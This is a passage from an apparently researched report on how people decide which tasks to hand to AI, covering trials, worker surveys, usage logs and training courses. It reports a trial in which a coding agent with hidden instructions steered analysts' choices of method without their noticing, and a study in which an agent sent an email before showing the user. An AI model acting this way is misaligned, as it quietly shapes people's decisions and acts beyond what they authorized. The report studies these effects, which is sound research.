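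The two trials used different tasks and mostly different developers, and both gave evidence that developers have some ability to judge which tasks to hand to AI. So it is more likely than not that developers can rank tasks, at least roughly, by how much time AI will save. Neither trial is precise enough to measure how well they do this or to score individual developers.

### A trial in which nobody can hold back tasks

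METR has since tried other methods, but none of them measures how well people choose which tasks to hand to AI. In its November 2026 pilot, everyone did the same task, so participants had none to hold back. METR also counted only the time people were actively working, which avoids the problem of timing someone who does other things while an agent runs. But all the participants used AI, and they did not choose what to delegate.

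METR has also studied 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with AI agents to examine whether such transcripts could put an upper limit on the time saved. They cover tasks that people chose to hand over, which the trial was missing, but someone still has to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. METR's latest assessment of AI's effect on research at Anthropic did not time tasks either. It drew on model performance, computing and staffing data, surveys and interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

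Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the tasks themselves. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) did this at Google in *How much does AI impact development speed?* They gave 96 engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But a single task can't test how well people choose what to delegate, so a study of that would need perhaps 20 or 30 tasks of different kinds, including some that the researchers expect AI to do very quickly.

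Each developer would forecast her time with and without AI on every task and say which tasks she would hand over. The researchers would then randomly assign her to do each task with or without AI. They could calculate the average saving on each task from everyone's times and score each developer's choices against those averages. Because every developer makes her forecasts before the random assignment, any effect of forecasting on her work should be similar with and without AI. The study therefore doesn't need to separate predictions from performance, as Yu and colleagues did to keep one from affecting the other.

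A task that takes 20 hours by hand is too long for this kind of trial. The researchers could set a four-hour limit and record how many people finish, which would still show a large advantage for AI. Some developers might refuse to work without AI even for a short, well-paid session. They could still make forecasts and choices, which the researchers could score against other people's times.

The main drawback is that the developers would be working on unfamiliar code. The first METR trial suggests that AI helps more with unfamiliar work, so it would probably save them more time than on their own projects. Their judgement might also be worse, because they would know less about what each task involves.

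Researchers studying developers' own projects could take every open task from the project records, so that developers don't decide which ones to submit. They could also make the random assignment less burdensome. A developer would say whether she wants to use AI on each task and have a 90% chance of getting her choice. She would lose AI on only a tenth of the tasks she wants it for, and the researchers could pay her extra for those.

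Splitting tasks unevenly between the two conditions requires a much larger trial. With a fraction *p* of the tasks in one condition, the number of tasks needed for a given margin of error is 1/[4*p*(1 − *p*)] times the number needed with an even split. A nine-to-one split requires about 2.8 times as many, so matching the margin of error of METR's second trial would take more than 2,200 tasks instead of 800. However, the trial would include the tasks that developers most wanted to give to AI.

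## What records and surveys show about choices at work

Few employers will run a trial with thousands of tasks, so most evidence about delegation in ordinary jobs comes from usage logs, which record what people ask an AI to do, and from surveys of workers.

A usage log contains only the tasks people handed over. If 30% of a company's chats are about editing, its staff might be handing over nearly all their editing or very little of it. To find out, a researcher would also need to know how much editing the staff did in total, which the log doesn't show. METR's second trial had the opposite gap, because developers held back the tasks they most wanted to give to AI.

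Logs also rarely show what happened after the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that its tool for analysing conversations with its model, Claude, doesn't show how people use the outputs. A draft that a worker pasted into a contract looks the same in the log as one she threw away. The log also doesn't show how the task would have gone without AI, so it can't be used alone to tell over-delegation from a good choice.

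A company can learn more by combining logs with its other records. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The rise can't simply be due to more productive people adopting AI first, though other things may have changed in the same months. But output per person doesn't show whether people handed the right tasks to AI.

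Surveys can cover the tasks people keep as well as those they hand over, but they depend on memory, and sometimes on guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. The bureau asked those who had used it in the last week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, and 31% said one to two. The developers in METR's first trial made the same kind of estimate, and they believed AI had saved them time although it had slowed them down. If most people err in the same direction, a larger survey won't correct the error.

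### Different choices about the same task

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked workers about their actual use of AI rather than hypothetical situations. Their nationally representative online survey of American workers ran in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They identified each worker's detailed occupation and looked up its ten most important tasks in O\*NET, the government database. The worker ticked the tasks she regularly did, and then the ones she had used generative AI to help with. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

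Adoption was highest for analysing data, interpreting information and writing, and lowest for manual work and work dealing directly with people or equipment. The ranking of tasks was stable from wave to wave, which suggests that people were not answering at random. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use it.

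If everyone who does a certain task were equally good at it, had the same AI and wanted the same things, the same choice would be best for all of them, unless using AI and not using it were equally good. If 40% used AI, then either they or the other 60% would be wrong, so at least 40% would have chosen badly.

None of these assumptions holds for real workers. An expert can be right to keep a task that a beginner should hand over. Some employers pay for good AI systems, while others forbid them. Two people who both "prepare reports" may prepare different kinds. The adoption rate also doesn't measure how much of a task people hand over, since it counts someone who asked for a few ideas the same as someone who lets AI write every report. The variation is a good reason to look for misallocation, but to find it, researchers would have to compare similar workers with the same tools and measure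 how well each choice turned out.

Some of the variation probably has little to do with workers' judgement. Bick and colleagues compared adoption with "exposure scores", earlier researchers' predictions of which work AI would affect. Depending on the score used, they explained 7% to 44% of the variation in adoption across tasks. Clerical and administrative tasks had high scores but relatively low adoption. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills, or face rules on compliance and data privacy. Adoption was higher than predicted in jobs with a lot of autonomy, where fewer rules limit AI use and people may gain more from getting more done. If that is right, some of the under-delegation in offices is the employer's choice. But exposure scores are predictions, like the ratings that language models gave to O\*NET tasks, so low adoption on a high-scoring task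 can also mean that the score is wrong.

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey results with task classifications of chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four sets of figures had a correlation above 0.4. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers sort chats into tasks. An O\*NET task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation, but the software that classifies chats usually has no information about the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks for help tightening a paragraph is drafting a legal document, but the chat looks like editing. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

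This criticism matters for delegation because economists have used chat classifications to estimate which occupations rely on AI most. An employer who took the classifications literally might think staff mostly hand over editing, when they are handing over parts of reports, contracts and research. Chat logs are more reliable for identifying broad activities. Writing was the most common use of AI in both OpenAI's data and earlier waves of the survey.

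### Tasks that became faster or slower

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers only ten common work tasks but gives more detail on how each one went. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July, drawing them from a randomly sampled panel. For each task, respondents said whether they used AI, how much of the task it did, how heavily they edited its output and whether the task now took less time.

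| How much of the task AI did | Tasks that took less time | Tasks that took more time |
|---|---|---|
| Part | 37% | about one in six |
| Most or all | 53% | about one in six |

These figures are shares of tasks, not amounts of time saved. AI rarely did most or all of a task. This was most common in designing computer systems and software, where only 10% of the workers who did the task reported it.

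It would be a mistake to conclude that people should hand over more of each task. Epoch AI points out that workers may give AI a larger part when they are trying to save time, or when the task is one that AI handles well. An invented example shows that the second explanation could account for the whole difference. Suppose AI saves time on 65% of the tasks that suit it and 25% of those that don't, however much of the task it does. If suitable tasks make up 70% of those that people hand over almost entirely, but 30% of those they hand over in part, the shares that become faster are

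0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 25% = 53%,

0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 25% = 37%.

In this example, nobody would gain by handing over more, and the gap between 37% and 53% would come entirely from workers' good judgement about which tasks suit AI. The survey can't distinguish this from a case where handing over more of a task itself saves time.

The tasks that became slower with AI are just as hard to interpret. Using AI for some of them may have been a mistake, but Epoch AI notes that people may also be doing more of the task than before, or doing it better. A worker who used to rush an analysis in two hours and now spends three on a more careful one may have chosen well.

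Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and substantially redid only 5%. Light editing can mean that the output was good or that nobody checked it closely. Epoch AI found no consistent link between how much people edited and whether they saved time.

One in five respondents said that AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. For these tasks, AI should be compared with the person who used to do the work, not with the person who delegates it. A manager who gives data to AI instead of an analyst has chosen well if the AI does better than the analyst, even if the manager could not have done the work. An answer key for such choices would need results from whoever did the task before.

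### Reasons to keep a task that AI could do

Judging choices only by speed and accuracy would count some sensible ones as mistakes, even with perfect data on both. Wheeler and colleagues asked each respondent about one use of an AI agent in each of nine areas of life, and measured several factors that might explain how much automation people wanted. People wanted less automation when they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling, and more when they expected it to save money or had already used AI for that task.

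Privacy worries varied a good deal between areas of life but didn't predict people's preferences once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors. One of those factors was trust in the agent. People who worry about their data probably trust the agent less, so the analysis may understate how much privacy matters. Rules about data can also stop workers from handing a task to AI, whatever they think of the risk.

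A person may also be glad to hand over most of a task but object to one step. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had the agent find a payment deadline in a folder, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task they rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5.

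Students reacted worst to the email task, where trust averaged 3.10 and the wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. Checking the assignment had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. Students objected when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", the regret that the agent did something the user would not have authorized, whether or not it did it well.

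The researchers think the cause was that an email can't be recalled and that somebody else sees it. That is plausible, but only one of the five tasks had the agent send something to another person, so the study can't separate the effects of these features from those of everything else about writing to a professor. The participants were also all new to such agents. The researchers told them to use the agent for every task, so the ratings measure how they felt about handing a task over, not whether they would have chosen to.

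Drafting and sending the email are better measured as separate tasks, because a student can be right to delegate the draft but send the email herself. An experimenter who scores only the finished email will record a success, even though the student got an outcome she didn't want.

### The decisions inside a task

A user can see that an email has been sent, but many tasks also contain choices that she may not notice she has handed over. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that users decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar assumption, that experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the work.

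In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end a programme that gave farms advice. The work took about an hour.

The analysis involved four choices of method, and both options were defensible in each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

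- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- adjust for differences between farms at one point in time, or compare how much the farms changed;
- estimate the effect for all members or only for the farms that enrolled;
- weight farms by how much they produce or count each one equally.

For each choice a participant faced, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. Participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

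A coin flip decided which of two options the agent favoured. Analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's preference from the first option to the second raised the share of analysts who chose the second by 72 percentage points.

The flip for the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the choices of method still had a large influence on the recommendation. The researchers could predict 82% of recommendations from the agent's four preferences on method alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the mechanism is easy to understand. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. If the advice leads farmers to spend more and grow more, the programme could meet that target on yield per hectare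 but miss it on yield per unit of cost.

Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake in the sense used so far. An analyst with no preference loses nothing by adopting the agent's preference, but some participants had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, as they would be by a colleague's. The trial did not include a human adviser for comparison.

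Strictly speaking, accepting the agent's argument for a method is reliance, since the analyst has seen the argument. But she faces a one-sided case only because she chose to delegate the analysis to an agent. Across an organisation, if fifty analysts use the same model and it recommends the same methods every time, their reports will agree more than the evidence warrants.

Afterwards, participants could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. But 77% of them used the agent's arguments to explain their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence. Surveys of workers have the same problem, since someone who says that AI did "part" of an analysis may correctly report how much of it the AI wrote but be mistaken about who chose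 the method.

The analysts would not necessarily have done better alone. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The trial randomized only the agent's preferences, not whether analysts used AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The gap is still large enough to make it plausible that the analysts were right to hand over the analysis but wrong to hand over the choice of method.

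The result is limited because the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and because the agent had instructions to favour an option each time. An ordinary agent may favour options less strongly, or argue for them less.

### Who in a firm decides

Workers don't always choose which tasks to hand to AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and groups their approaches into top-down automation, bottom-up experimentation and reorganizing around AI. When management automates a process, a worker's delegation rate is weak evidence of her judgement. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who are not a representative sample, and interviews can't show how common each pattern is. They are more useful for learning why people's choices diverge from their employers' interests.

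Many details of the interviews come from 虎嗅网's Chinese article *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a tool to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that the language was called Python. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard the same way but dropped the idea after working out the costs. Both were deciding whether to delegate work that no list of their job tasks would have included, since neither would have written the software by hand.

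Some people delegated to AI in ways that took up their colleagues' time. Staff at one company complained of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sent to the IT team. Reading them took far longer than the seconds the sender spent on them. This may be good delegation by the sender's standard, but probably not by the employer's.

Workers also had reasons to hide good choices about what to hand to AI. One executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week this freed up walking their dogs. Of the AI uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly benefited employees and 1% gave them more rest. Some managers used AI-written reports on workload and error rates to immediately ask staff why their efficiency had dropped. Cawley (2026)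 also reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

Reorganizing a company can change which tasks it should hand to AI, as well as who decides. Cawley's headline quotes one approach, which was to move people's jobs towards tasks that AI can't yet do. Some law firms had junior lawyers review AI's first drafts with senior lawyers, so that the juniors would still develop judgement. This also trains lawyers who can check drafts in five years' time, so the hours spent on it look wasteful if the firm scores only the document.

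### What a workplace would need to log

To score its people's choices, a company would need a record that begins before the choice. For each task in the sample, it would log:

- a description of the task, written before anyone decides who will do it, whether or not it then goes to AI;
- who made the choice, which AI was available, and how likely the person thought success was each way;
- any reason for keeping the task other than performance, such as a privacy rule, practice or enjoyment;
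- which decisions and actions the AI could take without asking, and the person's own view on important ones before the AI gave its view;
- the time people actively spent, including colleagues who had to read, check or repair the result;
- whether the result met a standard set in advance, judged by someone who doesn't know who did the work.

Logging every task would be too much work, so a random sample of perhaps ten per person per week is more realistic. Checking everything isn't feasible either. By August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic employees used interactively were already running for six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output. A company that collects these logs should also keep individual records away from line managers, or workers will have good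 reason to log whatever looks best.

The log would still not show how each task would have turned out under the option the person didn't choose. For tasks that people kept, the company can find this out fairly cheaply by running the AI on a copy of the task afterwards, without letting it send or change anything, and grading its output alongside the person's. For tasks that people delegated, the company would have to pay someone to do the work by hand, so it would check only a small random sample. Under-delegation is therefore much cheaper to detect than over-delegation.

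Suppose a department logs 1,000 tasks, of which staff keep 400 and delegate 600. They succeed at 90% of the tasks they keep, and the AI would have succeeded at 70% of those. The AI succeeds at 85% of the delegated tasks, and staff succeed at 75% of a random 60 that they do by hand. The estimated success rates are then

- staff's own choices: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 85% = 87%;
- everything by hand: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 75% = 81%;
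- everything to AI: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 85% = 79%.

Their choices seem to beat the better of the two alternatives by six points. But the comparison with doing everything by hand is based on only 60 tasks, and its margin of error is about seven points, so the true gain could be zero. To bring the margin down to three points, the department would need about 5,000 logged tasks, with 300 of the delegated ones done by hand.

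Even then, a company could not calculate what share of the possible gain it had achieved, because averages for kept and delegated tasks are not enough to work out which tasks should have been delegated. Some of the delegated tasks would have gone better by hand, and the 85% figure doesn't show them. Sorting tasks by type would uncover some of these mistakes, but each type would need its own sample done by hand, which is practical only for work the company does in large volumes.

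## Training people to choose better

A company that finds many bad choices in its log may want to train its staff. To tell whether a course worked, the company has to look separately at the tasks the AI does better and the tasks it does worse. Suppose a person delegates 60% of the first kind and 40% of the second before taking one of two courses.

| | Delegates when the AI is better | Delegates when the AI is worse | *d′* | Right choices if the AI is better at half the tasks |
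|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60% |
| After course A | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 60% |
| After course B | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 75% |

Course A mainly taught her to delegate more. She now hands over more of the tasks that suit the AI, but also more of those she should keep, and she chooses correctly no more often than before. Course B taught her to tell which tasks to hand over and which to keep.

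A badly designed test can make the two courses look almost equally good. If the AI is better at 80% of the test tasks, for example, the share of right choices rises from 60% to 72% after course A and to 75% after course B. The rule that Fügener and colleagues explained to participants had an effect rather like course A's, since it more than doubled delegation but hardly changed accuracy.

### General knowledge about AI

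The simplest training tells people what humans and AI are each good and bad at. In *AI Knowledge*, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) tested this with 111 people, of whom 56 read a short text and summarised it in two sentences. The text covered human strengths such as social intelligence, human weaknesses such as overconfidence, and AI's skill at finding patterns. It also explained that an image classifier can only choose from a fixed set of labels. All 111 people then decided whether to classify each of eight photographs themselves or delegate it to an AI. They had to pick a label even for the photographs they delegated, so delegating saved no effort.

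People who had read the text delegated 62% of the photographs, compared with 48% for the others. It is much less clear whether they also chose better. According to the fuller account in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (Pinski, 2024), the researchers had picked the eight hardest of 50 photographs, and participants labelled only 28% correctly. People who delegated more got more right, with accuracy about two points higher for every ten points of delegation. At that rate, the extra delegation would add about three points of accuracy, but Pinski reports no direct comparison of the two groups' accuracy. The test contained no easy photographs that people should clearly have kept, so it couldn't show whether the text had made them delegate too much.

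Participants also rated how well each photograph suited people and how well it suited AI. The text changed neither rating. Pinski argues that it made people act more consistently on their ratings, but the published figures give little support for this. The coefficient linking the AI rating to delegation was 0.085 without the text and 0.101 with it, a difference of only about a fifth of its standard error. The analysis also averaged each person's ratings and choices over all eight photographs, so it can't show whether anyone delegated the right ones.

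People who had read the text had just used AI more, but they were less inclined to keep using it in future. An employer might have dropped the training based on a satisfaction survey or called it a success based on the delegation rate, but neither measure would show whether people had learned to choose the right tasks to delegate.

### Information at the moment of choice

People may choose better if they can look up relevant facts about each case. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their age, education, occupation and working hours. Each participant saw 12 cases and decided which to delegate to an AI.

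One group could look up how income varied with each characteristic, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. Another could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each characteristic. A third group could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

| Information available | Accuracy compared with control | Cases delegated compared with control |
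|---|---|---|
| About income | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| About the AI | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

Only the 7.2-point gain is clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need both kinds of information because one helps them judge how likely they are to succeed and the other helps them judge how likely the AI is to succeed. This makes sense, since the right choice depends on comparing the two.

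The gain can't come only from delegating more. People delegated an extra 0.68 of a case out of 12, or 5.7%, so even if the AI had got every extra case right and people would have got every one wrong, accuracy would have risen by only 5.7 points. The rest must come from delegating more suitable cases or from answering the kept ones better, and Spitzer and colleagues think both happened. The information about income could easily have helped people answer better, because someone who knows that most people in an occupation earn over $50,000 can make a better guess.

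Participants also answered the cases they delegated, so researchers could separate these effects by scoring each group's delegation choices with the control group's accuracy on the same cases. This would keep any improvement in people's own answers from affecting the scores.

Participants in the experiment also had the information in front of them when they chose, so the result doesn't show that they would choose better without it, as they would have to after a training course. This may not matter to an employer that can keep the information on screen, but the employer would need accuracy figures for each kind of task its staff do, and few employers have those.

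### Lessons on where a model fails

A course on one model can directly teach people where that model fails. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this with questions about Wikipedia passages, using a simulated AI that always succeeded on some of 11 topics and always failed on the others.

Fifty people practised on nine questions. They answered each one themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples. After all nine, they wrote down what they had learned about when to use the AI. The test measured delegation, because they answered or delegated 15 new questions without seeing the AI's answers.

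Only 25 of the 50 people wrote down the right lessons, for example that the AI was good at questions about a certain topic. They averaged 62.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest. But people who read carefully will probably both learn the lessons and answer more questions correctly, so the difference may have little to do with the lessons.

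The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids that problem, but the groups differed in more than the lessons. People who had the lessons scored 58.2 overall, and people without them scored 57.6. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. That gave them useful information the taught group didn't have, so the trial can't show how much the lessons improved delegation.

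More worryingly, people who had learned the right lessons often didn't follow them. The AI scored only 53.4 on the questions they delegated, compared with 46.7 across the whole test. It was always right on some topics, so if they had delegated only those, it would have scored close to 100. A course therefore has to test whether people follow the lessons, not just whether they can state them.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) later automated the search for lessons. The software looked for groups of cases in which people tended to trust the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignore it when they should have used it. A language model then described each group in words, such as "clear, uncongested highways at night". People practised on an example from each group and saw how often they and the AI were right on similar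 cases.

In one experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. They could see the AI's answers, so the experiment tested reliance.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| Practice with feedback, using groups found by other software | 80.4% |
| Full lessons | 82.6% |
| Full lessons plus a recommendation on each photograph | 79.9% |

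The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and people who had them also worked faster. The improvement over simple practice with feedback was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so it's unclear how much the written descriptions added.

The same method had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people alone, and its explanations sometimes included a note that the question lacked the information needed to answer it. Mozannar and colleagues think people could already tell fairly well when to trust it for these reasons. If so, lessons like these should help most when the person and the AI are about equally good overall but good at different things, and when the AI gives little sign of when it is wrong.

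### Feedback after each choice

People might not need a course if they could learn from the results of their own choices, but the evidence that they can is mixed. Feedback made no difference when Fügener's participants delegated images. But when each question clearly belonged to one of two kinds, more than half of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants found the best plan after 60 results. Experience without a comparison can even make people's choices worse. People who used a chatbot on two simple tasks then used it more often on other tasks, although it slowed them down.

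Feedback also works slowly, because Biswas and colleagues found that people learn from each answer at only about half the correct speed. The person in the earlier example starts a grammar task believing, as firmly as if she had seen ten answers, that the AI is right 70% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. At the correct speed, she would need about 30 answers to lower her estimate to 40%. At half that speed, she would need about 150, and few people give an AI the same kind of task that many times before the AI changes.

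Telling her the success rate would be much quicker, but she might not keep believing it. Earlier research cited by Mozannar and colleagues found that an AI's stated accuracy affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the AI work. A good course would probably state the rate and then show a few typical successes and failures, as the lessons in the traffic-light experiment did.

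Feedback on real work also shows a person only the result of the option she chose. During training, she should see the result of doing each task herself and the result of handing it to AI. This is easy to arrange with practice tasks but expensive with real work.

### Few trials with language models and agents

None of these experiments tested whether people could learn which tasks to give to a modern language model or agent. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taught people this and then scored their choices, although an unpublished or little-known one may exist.

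Part of the reason is that, as Wheeler and colleagues point out, most research on trust and reliance has given people AI help with tasks the researchers selected, while the person kept the final decision. According to *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers still need to find out how trust in an agent affects what people delegate to it and how the work turns out.

Teaching people to use a language model well is different from teaching them when to use it. The BCG consultants who learned to write better prompts did no better on the problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and may have done worse.

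### Checklists and courses in use

Employers need advice before these trials are finished, and several people and companies already offer guidance on what to delegate. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes the Human–AI Integration Framework, a set of procedures for teams that work with AI. The framework includes a matrix for deciding how much of a task to hand over, based on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on the same kind of task.

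Here is how the biology teacher might use it for two of her jobs.

| | Attendance notes into a table | Reply to a worried parent |
|---|---|---|
| How well defined | high | low |
| How easy to check | high | low |
| Consequence of an error | low | medium |
| AI's record on such tasks | established | emerging |
| Result | level 3: AI does it, she checks a sample | level 1: she writes it, AI may help |

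These answers seem sensible. The matrix also requires evidence about the particular kind of task, which should stop people from assuming that an AI good at planning trips will also be good at grammar. An AI that has never done a kind of task counts as "unproven", however good it is at other things.

But the matrix doesn't account for how well the teacher would do the job herself or how long it would take her. A fast typist and a slow one would get the same answer about the attendance notes. The matrix is therefore better for deciding how closely to supervise an AI than whether a person or the AI should do the work.

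The framework may also be hard to apply consistently. In Bara's example of a software team, the AI has an emerging record on user documentation, and errors would have medium consequences. The nearest row of the matrix gives level 1, but the team uses level 2, in which the AI writes the text and a person reviews all of it. For a script that moves customer data, the nearest row rules out AI, yet the team lets AI assist. Both exceptions may be justified, but if the framework's own example departs from the matrix, two managers could easily reach different answers about the same task.

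Bara hasn't tested the framework with real teams and describes its thresholds as estimates that need checking. In an inexpensive first test, ten managers could independently classify the same 50 tasks, and researchers could measure how often they agreed with each other and with an answer key.

Companies that make AI also teach delegation. Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a free online course from 2025, has a 15-minute lesson on it, based on a framework by Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller. The lesson breaks delegation into understanding the goal and the work involved, knowing what different AI systems can do, and dividing the work between person and AI. It teaches that learners need expertise in their own field as well as knowledge of AI, which fits the finding by Spitzer and colleagues that people needed both kinds of information.

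In the exercise, learners choose a small task, such as planning a meeting, and discuss with Claude which parts to delegate. This may help them notice that a task has parts, some of which they would rather do themselves. But they never find out whether their plan was good, because nobody does the task both with and without delegating those parts. Their advice about what AI can do also comes from Claude, which may be wrong about its own abilities and is made by a company that earns money when people use it.

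Anthropic publishes no results with the lesson to show that it improves people's choices. The lesson could well be worth 15 minutes of someone's time, but an employer who needs staff to choose better would have to test whether it works.

### Whether lessons survive a new model

A lesson about where one model fails may be wrong for the next model. Mozannar and colleagues note that people have to update their idea of what an AI can do whenever it changes, but their experiments kept the AI the same.

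Suppose the person in the example of the two courses at the start of this section has 100 tasks. The old model was better than her at 50 of them. A new model is better than her at those 50 and at 25 others, but she still chooses as she did before.

| | *d′*, old model | *d′*, new model | Right choices, old model | Right choices, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 0.51 | 0.34 | 60% | 55% |
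| Course A | 0.59 | 0.37 | 60% | 65% |
| Course B | 1.35 | 0.88 | 75% | 62.5% |

After course B, she is still much better at telling tasks apart than after course A, but she now makes slightly fewer right choices. She keeps most of the 25 tasks that the new model has learned to do, because she learned that the AI was bad at them. Course A benefits by luck, because it taught her to delegate more just before the AI improved.

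Lessons about a person's own weaknesses should outlast lessons about a particular model, because they stay true when the AI changes, at least until the person's skills change. Earlier work cited in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* found that correcting people's confidence in themselves improved both their results with AI and their delegation. The habit of trying a new model on a few familiar tasks should also last, but a list of topics that one model gets wrong will probably be out of date within months.

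Starting again with each model slows delegation. Bara's framework requires at least three successful cycles at level 1, five at level 2 and eight at level 3 before a kind of task can reach level 4, where the AI works mostly on its own. With two-week cycles, this takes at least 32 weeks, so no task would ever reach level 4 if the company changed models twice a year and treated each new one as unproven. That may be a reasonable precaution for important work, but for attendance notes it would waste much of what the new model offers.

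### A trial that would test this

A good trial would randomly assign people in similar jobs to one of three courses of equal length. The first would teach them where a current model fails and how to test a new one. The second would teach prompt writing, to control for the effects of practice and attention. The third would only encourage people to delegate more, so that researchers could tell whether the first course improves people's choices or just increases how much they delegate.

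Everyone would take a test before the course, another right after it and a third six weeks later. Each test would have 60 tasks that participants hadn't seen before. According to a recent answer key, half of the tasks would be better done by the AI. Some tasks would be of kinds that no course had covered. Participants would choose which tasks to delegate without seeing the AI's output, and researchers would pay them according to how well the tasks turned out.

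In the third test, the researchers would randomly give half of each group a newer model. They would tell these people about the change and show them the new model attempting five tasks. The researchers would need a separate answer key for the new model, and would have to choose the 60 tasks again so that it was better at only half of them.

The main result would be each group's *d′*, reported alongside willingness to delegate. A test of 60 tasks would add random error of about 0.33 to each person's score. If people's true *d′* has a standard deviation of 0.5, the study would need about 63 people on each course to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two courses. With three courses and two models, about 380 people would need to complete the last test, and the researchers should recruit more because some will drop out.

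If the first course helped only people who kept the old model, they probably learned mostly facts about that model. If it also helped people who switched models, they learned something more general, and an employer wouldn't have to repeat the whole course with each release.

The same design could work for delegating to agents. The interface in *Delegating or Doing?* already records whether people change a database themselves or hand the operation to an agent. Researchers could add a course beforehand, include some deletions that are hard to undo, and penalize mistakes on those more heavily.

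## Models that say when a task suits them badly

People would have less to relearn with each new model if the model flagged tasks it was likely to fail. These flags can be based on a success forecast, which is a model's estimate, before it starts a task, of the chance that it will complete it. A researcher can get a forecast by giving the model the task description and asking for a probability, then check it by having the model attempt the task, preferably several times.

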